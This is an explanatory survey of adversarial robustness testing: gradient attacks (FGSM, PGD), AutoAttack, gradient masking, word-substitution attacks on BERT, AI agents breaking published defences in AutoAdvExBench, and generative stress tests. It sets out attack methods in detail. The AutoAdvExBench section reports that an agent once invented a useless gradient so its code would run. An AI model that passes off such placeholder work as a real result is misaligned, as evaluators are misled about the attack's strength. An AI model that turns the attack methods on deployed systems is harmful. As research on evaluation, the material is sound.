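A rule such as "add fog" makes the same change whichever model is being tested, but a tester who has the model can use a program to find the small change most likely to make that model fail. These programs are called attacks, and researchers have used them on image classifiers for more than ten years.

A classifier's loss L measures how wrong its answer is. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident of the correct label and large when it is confident of another. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss, while an attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation problem:

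maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the photograph as a list of numbers, usually the brightness of each colour at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is its correct label. The perturbation δ lists the change to each number, ‖δ‖ is its overall size, and ε is the largest size the tester allows.

A norm is a way to measure the size of a list of changes. The table gives the four common norms for two perturbations of an image stored as 1,000 numbers.

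| Norm | What it measures | All 1,000 numbers change by 0.03 | One number changes by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest single change | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the sizes of all the changes | 30 | 0.9 |
| ℓ0 | How many numbers change | 1,000 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 lets every pixel change, but by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ℓ0 limit of ten lets at most ten pixels change, by any amount. A model can therefore look robust under one norm and fragile under another. Most studies use ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

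The limit on how much each pixel can change is a rough substitute for the real requirement that the correct label stay the same. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left makes no difference to a person, but it can change many pixels by far more than 0.03, so a test with that limit excludes it. A limit that is too high lets the attack change what the picture shows. The right limit depends on the images. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, nearly every pixel is black or white, so *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) could use a limit of 0.25 that still left the digits easy to read.

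### One step along the gradient

The gradient of the loss, g = ∇ₓL, tells the attacker how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when δᵢ = ε wherever gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε wherever it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

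x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The loss rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. The method needs only one gradient per image, and software for training networks already computes gradients, so a tester can attack a large test set quickly.

A simple classifier might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, add up the results, and answer "fox" if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and a photograph of a fox scores 1. The attack lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises each input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, and together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.0015 = 1.5. The score drops from 1 to −0.5, so the classifier no longer answers "fox".

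Random changes of the same size would almost cancel out. If each input moved up or down by 0.03 at random, the score would typically shift by 0.0015 × √1,000 ≈ 0.05, about a twentieth of the shift needed for the attack to succeed. This is one way a model can do well in an average-case test and badly in a worst-case one. The effect of the attack also depends on the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and the same weights, it would shift the score by only 0.15, but an ordinary photograph has a hundred thousand numbers or more.

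For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. The linear formula is only an approximation for a neural network, but one of their networks still misclassified 89.4% of digits altered with the same ε.

One explanation for why networks are vulnerable to small input changes is that they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. If the explanation were right, an image and the version altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path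 in a random direction. The gradient evidently gives a harmful direction even though the network is not linear along it.

### Many small steps

When the loss is not linear, the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
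2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each input by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If an input is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, reset it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point.

The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong answer. In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

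xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π is the reset in step 4, called a projection. Suppose a pixel started at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. If it has reached 0.525 and its gradient is positive, the next step takes it to 0.535 and the projection returns it to 0.53. (The attack climbs the loss, but this is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.)

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used fairly typical settings of 20 steps, a step size of ε/4 and three random starts. Twenty steps of that size add up to 5ε, while the range allowed for each input value is 2ε wide. The attack can therefore cross the whole range and still reverse direction if the gradient changes sign, which FGSM cannot do.

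An attack that increases the loss in small steps might get stuck at a low local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. For each image, the runs ended at widely separated points but reached similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it can't rule out a few isolated points with a much higher loss. The conjecture also doesn't help when a model's gradients are useless, which is a common problem with proposed defences.

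### Attacking a model from outside

FGSM and PGD need white-box access, and companies seldom release the parameters of their commercial models. There are two main kinds of black-box attack.

A score-based attack makes a small change to the input, keeps it if the model's confidence in the correct label falls, and otherwise tries another. Testing every pixel separately would take a hundred thousand queries or more for one photograph, so practical methods change patches of pixels at once. A decision-based attack uses only the final label, which gives it less information.

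A transfer attack doesn't need the target model's parameters. The tester computes adversarial examples against a second model, whose parameters are available, and then tries them on the target. This often works because models with different designs and training data tend to fail on many of the same altered images.

Both methods usually find fewer failures than an attack with full access to the model. Mądry and colleagues' most resistant CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 46% of images under their strongest attacks, but more than 64% under transfer and other black-box attacks. A tester without access to the network's internals could have overestimated its robustness by 18 points.

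In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that subtly altered images still misled production vision-language models about what the images showed.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

A classifier f's true robust accuracy is the share of test examples for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Testers can't try every δ, because even if each of an image's 1,000 input values could only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, there would be 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Instead, they count the examples that survive the attacks they try. Anyone can confirm a failure by running the model on the altered image, but if the attacks miss a failure, the example is counted as a success. The true robust accuracy can therefore be lower than the measured figure but never higher.

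Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary photographs right. FGSM finds a failure for 400 of the 900, so a tester who uses only FGSM reports a robust accuracy of 50%. PGD finds a failure for 750 of the 900, so a tester who uses PGD reports 15% for the same model. Even 15% may be too high, because another attack might find more failures.

A defence scores better against a weaker attack, so researchers who propose one have an incentive to test it weakly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Some defences come with a mathematical proof that, for certain examples, no allowed change can alter the model's correct answer. The share of such examples is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For other defences, the reliability of the reported robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack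 used to measure it.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Many failed defences made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds each of the fox classifier's 1,000 inputs to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Increasing an input from 0.520 to 0.521 leaves its rounded value at 0.5, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, so the measured robust accuracy is about as high as the ordinary accuracy.

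Rounding the inputs makes the classifier no safer. If the attacker changes every input by 0.03 in the same directions as before, about 30% of the inputs, or 300, cross a rounding boundary (assuming their values are evenly spread), and the rounded value of each changes by 0.1. The score falls by about 300 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.5, the same as without rounding.

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. For the rounding defence, the tester could compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent, then put the rounding back and check whether the altered image fools the whole system. If a defence adds random noise, the tester could, for example, average the gradient over many runs. If a defence rejects inputs that look suspicious, the attack has to get past the detector as well as the classifier. Each new defence may need a new attack, which takes skill and time to find.

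Testers can look for signs that an attack is failing. With inputs between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attack turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no model could be right on more than 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. If robust accuracy under PGD is 40% at that limit, the attack isn't working.

Another sign that an attack with full access to a model underestimates the worst case is that a transfer attack causes more errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second digit network partly on FGSM examples, a defence known as adversarial training. This network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples computed on itself, but 19.6% of those computed on the original network. An attacker with full access to the second network could also have used the original network's examples, so the 17.9% figure underestimated the worst-case error rate.

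### AutoAttack

Researchers who tested their own defences used to choose the attack's step size, number of steps and loss function themselves, and a poor choice could make a weak defence look strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune.

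| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss |
| APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one |
| FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the answer |
| Square Attack | Changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, using scores but no gradients |

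The second loss, DLR, deals with a simple kind of gradient masking. If a developer multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000, the predicted class stays the same, but its computed probability can round to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, and APGD-CE stops changing the input. The DLR loss divides one difference between class scores by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels out. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it still works when they are all uninformative.

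An example counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Combining attacks helps even when no single one is especially strong. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test photographs right, and two attacks each find failures for 300 of those 900, with 150 photographs in common. Either attack alone would put robust accuracy at 60%. Together they find failures for 450 photographs, which lowers it to 45%.

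Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on defences that other researchers had published. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives their results for the 49 defences that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than in the original publication. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 defences, and more than thirty for eight of those.

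AutoAttack always uses the same four attacks, so developers can design defences that happen to stop those four but not others. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, known as adaptive attacks. These are especially useful when AutoAttack displays a warning that its robustness estimate may be too high. The leaderboard lists the best available estimate for each model, whichever attack produced it.

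### How attack settings change the ranking

AutoAttack's designers picked its four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to choose the combination. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extended this to attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. After finding this perturbation for each image, a tester can compute robust accuracy at any limit ε as the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. One set of runs therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε, whereas AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at a single ε.

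Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles step by step, each time adding the attack, or the extra computing time for an attack already included, that brought the largest improvement per query to the model. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. To score an ensemble, they compared its curve with the one obtained by running every attack in their collection and keeping the best result for each image. A score of 100 means the curves are identical.

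| Norm | AutoAttack, average score | Largest new ensemble, average score | Models on which the ensemble did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 |

The improvement under ℓ∞, the most widely used norm, is tiny. The scale also favours the new ensembles, because their component attacks come from the same collection that defines a score of 100. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation limits per model and joined the points with straight lines, which adds some error. The results suggest that AutoAttack was already close to the best available attacks under ℓ∞, but further from them under ℓ2.

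RobustBench ranks ℓ∞ defences for ImageNet at a limit of 4/255, but the ranking changes with the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five. They report only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross above the standard limit, so most of the ℓ∞ reordering presumably happens below it, where accuracy on unaltered images counts for more. A claim that one defence is "more robust" than another therefore needs a norm and a limit, or preferably the curves for both defences.

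Durgule attacked a small network trained on pictures of clothing and looked for signs of robustness in how the attack progressed. The average loss rose in much the same way for two versions of the network with very different robust accuracies. The number of attack steps before the first wrong answer separated them better. A tester therefore can't infer how robust a model is from a loss that rises smoothly and then levels off, and still has to count the failures.

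Stronger attacks also keep appearing. *SDM* (2026) presents a white-box attack that succeeds more often than earlier attacks while using similar compute. A new attack can lower a previously reported robust accuracy but not raise it, so the date of an evaluation is worth reporting along with the attack and its settings.

### Why text is harder

An attacker can make a pixel 3% brighter but can't change a word by such a small amount. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, and a program can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers, but a small step along the gradient nearly always lands at a point that doesn't correspond to any text. The attacker has to replace whole words or characters instead, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the length of the text.

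Text also has no equivalent of the ℓ∞ limit to keep the meaning fixed. Changing each pixel by 3% almost never turns an image of a fox into one of a deer, but changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Even a close synonym can change it. Calling a film "a cheap thriller" criticizes it, while calling it "an inexpensive thriller" describes its budget.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) presented TextFooler, a well-known attack that tries to handle both problems. It needs only the model's confidence scores and works through a text one word at a time.

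1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this effect.
2. Take the highest-ranked word not yet tried, and list words that a table of word similarities places close to it. Keep those that are the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the text, and discard any version that a separate model judges too different in meaning from the original.
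4. If any remaining version changes the target model's answer, stop and return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise keep the substitution that lowers confidence the most, and go back to step 2.

On film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. This result may overstate BERT's weakness, since it relies on the automatic checks of meaning in steps 2 and 3. Word similarity is a poor check because words with related but different meanings often appear in the same contexts.

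Wang, Xu and colleagues measured how often such checks fail when they built *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE) in 2021. They applied 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, to several tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and had people examine the results. About 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well. They rejected these and kept only examples that people still labelled correctly.

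A rejection rate that high can reverse the conclusion of a test. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 reviews and an attack changes its answer on 75 of those 90, so the reported robust accuracy is 15%. If people reject nine in ten of the altered reviews, only seven or eight real failures remain, and robust accuracy rises to about 82%. That may be too high, because the attack stopped at the first edit that worked, and some reviews with a rejected edit may also have a valid one. Without human checks, measured robust accuracy for text can be either too high or far too low, whereas for images with a sensible limit on the size of the change it can only be too high.

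These attacks were developed when language models were much smaller. Golsefid's tests showed that newer models withstand many typos and paraphrases, but nobody had searched for the ones that would harm those models most. The results therefore measure average-case robustness and do not show how the models would perform against a search like TextFooler's.

### Can AI agents carry out the evaluation?

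AutoAttack automates the standard part of an evaluation, but adaptive attacks still need an expert to study each defence. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language-model agents can do this work for image classifiers. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ limit, and must produce altered images that the defended classifier gets wrong. The agent succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

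The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, and another 24 defences that Google researchers had rewritten as clear, simple exercises for a course. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable papers but could not get most of the code to run after a few hours' work on each.

The study splits the task into four steps. The table shows for how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each step. It was the best single agent in the first version of the study.

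| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image and get a probability for each class | 31 |
| Make the whole calculation differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences before it could test their robustness, mostly because it could not rewrite complicated image-processing code in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other attacks failed because of gradient masking. In one case, the agent gave a non-differentiable step a made-up gradient that added up the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless for finding adversarial examples.

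Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published the latest scores in the July 2025 conference version. The table also includes the first version's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 are almost level on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. The exercises would therefore be a poor guide to which agent to use for a real evaluation. (The figure of 13% is itself uncertain, since a chart in the first version credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine of the 51 defences, or about 18%.)

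Attacks on some of the defences had already been published and may have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because success rates hardly improved even when they gave an agent the relevant attack paper. They also caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence fails, since some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

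Running the agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version. Most of the obstacles in that version were ordinary software problems, such as old libraries and untidy code. Agents have become much better at software work since mid-2025, so current ones would probably break more of these defences. But the benchmark's pass mark is lower than a full evaluation requires. An agent that cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 44% passes, although a better attack might have cut it to 5%.

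## Generating test examples with learned models

A generative model learns what scenes look like from a large collection of images, so testers can use one to produce a fox in a snowy field, a backpack in a wheat field or a patient's X-ray as another scanner might have recorded it. An attack such as PGD makes only slight changes to a photograph, though it can alter every pixel. ImageNet-C's fog makes larger changes by following a formula, but no simple formula could put snow on the fox's back and hide the grass.

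When a generator changes the scene, it may also change the correct label. Unlike a formula that adds fog, it produces the whole image, so a picture meant to show a fox may no longer look like one.

### Searching for a nearby image

An early approach used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the other network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The possible values of z make up the latent space. Nearby points in this space usually give similar images, so a small move may thicken a pen stroke, whereas a pixel attack would add speckle.

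Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched the latent space for images that change a classifier's answer. They first trained an inverter I, which finds the point I(x) that corresponds to an image x. For a classifier f, their adversarial example is x* = G(z*), where z* is the solution to

minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The basic search has four steps.

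1. Find the latent point for a test image.
2. Draw 5,000 random points within a small distance of it.
3. Generate an image from each point and run the classifier on it.
4. If any answer changes, return the image from the closest such point. Otherwise widen the distance and draw again.

The search uses only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on models without gradients. On handwritten digits, the average distance to an adversarial example was 1.24 for a random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) with 90.45% accuracy, and 1.61 for LeNet, an early neural network with 98.71% accuracy. The distance also tended to rise with accuracy across 80 other classifiers, so Zhao and colleagues proposed using it to evaluate models without labelled data.

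The method's weakness is that it requires the classifier's answer to change but not the correct label to stay the same. When the task was to tell churches from towers, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. A classifier that switches to "tower" after such a change may be right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can alter the class, and more accurate classifiers need larger changes to fool them. In their pilot study, people judged that 88% of the digits that fooled the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those that fooled LeNet. The questions covered how natural the digits looked and how close they were to the originals, but not which digit people saw.

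Later work improved the search. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025), for example, replaces independent random draws with a population of latent points that evolves towards successful attacks.

### Prompting for unusual combinations

Most newer methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. A written prompt guides this process, so the tester can describe the wanted change in words.

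In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Typical prompts were "a backpack in the wheat field" and "a knitted backpack". They kept only the images that a ResNet-50 and three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, all got wrong. Graduate students and 679 online workers then checked that the remaining images showed the right object, and 4,835 passed.

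The table shows the accuracy of five models that were not used for the selection. For three of them, Zhang and colleagues also selected real ImageNet photographs by the same rule.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Real photographs selected for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% | not reported |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% | not reported |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
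| LLaVa | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Selection seems to account for much of the drop, since all three models did worse on the selected real photographs (last column) than on ImageNet-D. Before selection, the largest CLIP model, one of the four used as filters, recognised about 94–96% of the generated images, compared with 74.6% of real ImageNet photographs. Unusual backgrounds and materials alone therefore did little harm to that model.

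The bottom two rows also can't be compared with the top three. LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 answer in free text, so Zhang and colleagues gave them a choice between the correct object and the wrong object that CLIP rated most likely. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVa's 49.7% was no better than chance.

These results describe models from 2024 or earlier, but ImageNet-D is still hard for some stronger image classifiers. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) reports 19.69% accuracy for a group that includes DINOv2 and SigLIP, two widely used image models from 2023.

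Their own pipeline replaces the human checks with automatic ones. It starts from a plain caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and repeats five steps up to three times.

1. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, proposes edits that add another object, change a descriptive detail or change the setting.
2. A second language model computes the perplexity of each caption, and the pipeline drops captions with a perplexity of 80 or more.
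3. An image generator draws one picture for each remaining caption.
4. An object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there.
5. A ResNet-50 classifies the pictures, and the caption whose picture gives the highest loss becomes the starting point for the next round.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a caption with N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

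A perplexity of 80 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely tokens. Filtering by perplexity catches garbled captions but misses captions that describe impossible scenes. One caption that passed had a dragonfly "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets".

Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification, and by about 23% when current vision-language models such as Qwen and Gemma answered questions about pictures. Sivakumar and colleagues measured these drops against accuracy on the original photographs, so the figures include any effect of moving from real to generated pictures as well as the effect of the edits. Selecting for high loss also concentrates label errors, as it does when people select real examples, and no person reviews the generated images that the detector passes.

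### Varying the strength of a shift

A prompt can specify snow, but it gives little control over how much. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a test in which a shift such as snow or fog increases gradually in the same picture. It covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, six of them weather conditions and eight of them styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo.

They first used textual inversion to make Stable Diffusion's ordinary output more like ImageNet. For each class, they learned a new "word", a list of numbers that replaces the class name in the prompt, without changing the generator's own parameters. This reduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ, from 33.8 to 27.1. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures rose from 68% to 74%.

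Next, they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for every combination of class and shift, 1,400 in all. An adapter is a small set of changes to a network's parameters. A full change to a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters would need a million numbers, but a rank-4 adapter writes the change as the product of a 1,000 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 1,000 matrix, which needs only 8,000. Each adapter learned the difference between a prompt for the class and a prompt for the class "in heavy snow", for example. The generator's parameters then become

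θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

where s is the scale of the shift. At s = 0 the picture has no added snow, and a larger s usually gives more. Dünkel and colleagues used six scales from 0 to 2.5 and started each series from the same random noise. They also left the adapter off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, when the generator settles the layout, so that the animal would keep roughly the same shape and position.

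A classifier's failure point on a picture is the smallest scale at which it gives a wrong answer:

s_fail = min {s : f(X(s)) ≠ c}

where X(s) is the picture at scale s and c is its class. If a classifier recognises a fox at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, its failure point is 1.5. Under snow, failures built up gradually. Under the cartoon style, many came at once, at around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have switched to "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. That is arguably a fair description of a cartoon, so some of these failures may come from the labels and not from the classifiers.

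People could clearly see the intended shift in 24% of pictures at scale 1 and in 84% at scale 2.5. An automatic check found that raising the scale by 0.5 strengthened the shift in only 73% of cases, so the scale can't be read as a physical measure such as centimetres of snow.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers, and their ranking often depended on the scale. The table gives the average accuracy of four of these classifiers over all 14 shifts.

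| Classifier | Scale 0 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 88% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 85% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 86% | 82% |

CLIP was last of the four on unshifted pictures and first under the strongest shifts. Rankings also changed with the strength of a single shift. Under the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) beat the other architectures when the shift was weak but did worse than them when it was strong, while the order under the cartoon style stayed the same at every strength. A test that used only one strength of each shift would miss these reversals.

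### Removing pictures that no longer show the class

Strong shifts often destroy the object in the picture. In a trial with snow and cartoon styles, Dünkel and colleagues started with 2,966 series of pictures that showed the right class at scale 0. At scale 1.5, 92% of the series still clearly showed it, but at scale 2.5 only 71% did. Without a filter, a classifier would be marked wrong for missing objects that were no longer there.

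Earlier filters used CLIP to measure how well a picture matches the text "a picture of a fox" and removed poor matches. CLIP can fail to recognise an unusual but valid fox, so Dünkel and colleagues combined four measures:

- how well the picture matches a prompt that names the class, according to CLIP;
- how well it matches a prompt that names both the class and the shift, also according to CLIP;
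- how similar it is to the unshifted picture by CLIP's image features;
- how similar it is to the unshifted picture by the features of DINOv2, which learned from images without captions.

The filter removes a picture if at least two of the four measures fall below their thresholds. It was tested on pictures from the trial, for which people had labelled the difficult cases.

| Filter | Out-of-class pictures removed (true positive rate) | Valid pictures removed (false positive rate) |
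|---|---|---|
| CLIP text match | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Four measures combined | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated pictures no longer show the class. The CLIP filter removes 90 of these, along with 324 of the 900 valid pictures. The combined filter removes 88 invalid pictures and 108 valid ones. Both leave a set in which fewer than 2% of the pictures are out of class, but the CLIP filter discards three times as many valid pictures. The valid pictures that are discarded tend to be the hard ones. Dünkel and colleagues found that as the shift grew, ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on CLIP-filtered pictures than on pictures that people had labelled as valid. With the combined filter, the accuracy curve nearly matched the one for the human-labelled pictures.

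The final benchmark keeps a series only if its pictures at all six scales pass. This rule left 192,168 of 420,000 pictures. In a random sample of 300, people judged that three did not show the intended class.

### The same patient on a different scanner

Hospitals often want to know how a classifier will perform on a new scanner before they have enough diagnosed cases from it. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, used a causal generative model to estimate how existing patients' images would have looked if taken on a different scanner.

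A causal model needs an assumption about what influences what. For chest X-rays, the assumption is that the type of scanner and the patient's recorded sex both affect the image but have no causal effect on each other. The model works in three steps.

1. From a real X-ray and its recorded scanner and sex, infer latent variables that capture everything else about the image, such as the shape of the ribs and heart.
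2. Replace the scanner type or the recorded sex with another value.
3. Generate a new image from the changed value and the same latent variables.

Reusing the latent variables is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy while changing the features associated with the scanner or recorded sex. The result is called a counterfactual image. Stammel and colleagues describe the anatomy as "largely" preserved, but radiologists have not yet evaluated the images. The generative model was also trained without diagnoses, so its training did not specifically teach it to preserve signs of pneumonia.

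The researchers checked these tests against real shifts. For chest X-rays, they trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one manufacturer's scanners, Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other's. They also trained on one recorded sex and tested on the other, and changed manufacturer and sex together. For mammograms, they trained breast density classifiers on one scanner and tested them on three others. They matched the real OOD images to the ID ones, by age and pneumonia status for X-rays and by density for mammograms, so that label shift would not explain the results.

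They then compared the change in performance on counterfactual images with the change on real OOD images. As a further comparison, they altered the original images with five simple perturbations of gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. Kendall's τ, in the last two columns, measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| Shift | Correlation with real change, counterfactual | Correlation, best simple perturbation | Kendall's τ, counterfactual | Kendall's τ, best simple perturbation |
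|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex, X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex, X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower |

The correlation of 0.93 makes the scanner test look more precise than it is. Classifier performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images. A test that gets these two directions right will show a high correlation even if it ranks the classifiers poorly within each direction. The τ of 0.49 means the counterfactual and real results agreed on the order of only about three quarters of the pairs, ignoring ties.

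For classifiers moved to Philips images, the counterfactual test's estimate of the change in average precision (a score from 0 to 1) was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best simple perturbation. For the move to IDC, blur did about as well as the counterfactual test (0.031 against 0.032). On mammograms, the counterfactual test predicted the direction of the change correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated some losses, especially on the Senograph 2000D.

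The simple perturbations were at a disadvantage because they contain no information about the new scanner. In the mammogram study, a brightened image is the same whichever of the three scanners the classifier will be used with, so brightness cannot predict how the scanners will differ. But the causal model had learned from images taken on those scanners. The results therefore show that knowing what the new scanner's images look like helps a great deal, but not that a causal model is the only way to use that knowledge. A hospital could use Stammel and colleagues' method only if it has images from the new scanner, though they don't need to come with diagnoses.

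### Generated images are themselves a shift

The main objection to all of these tests is that generated pictures differ from photographs even when no shift is intended. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to tell real pictures from the output of diffusion models, most of which were more than 98% accurate. One network reached 99.78% with only the central 16 × 16 pixels of each picture. As a check, networks were also trained to separate two sets of pictures from the same generator, and their accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance. The generators date from 2024 or earlier, and their traces were easiest to detect in fine detail.

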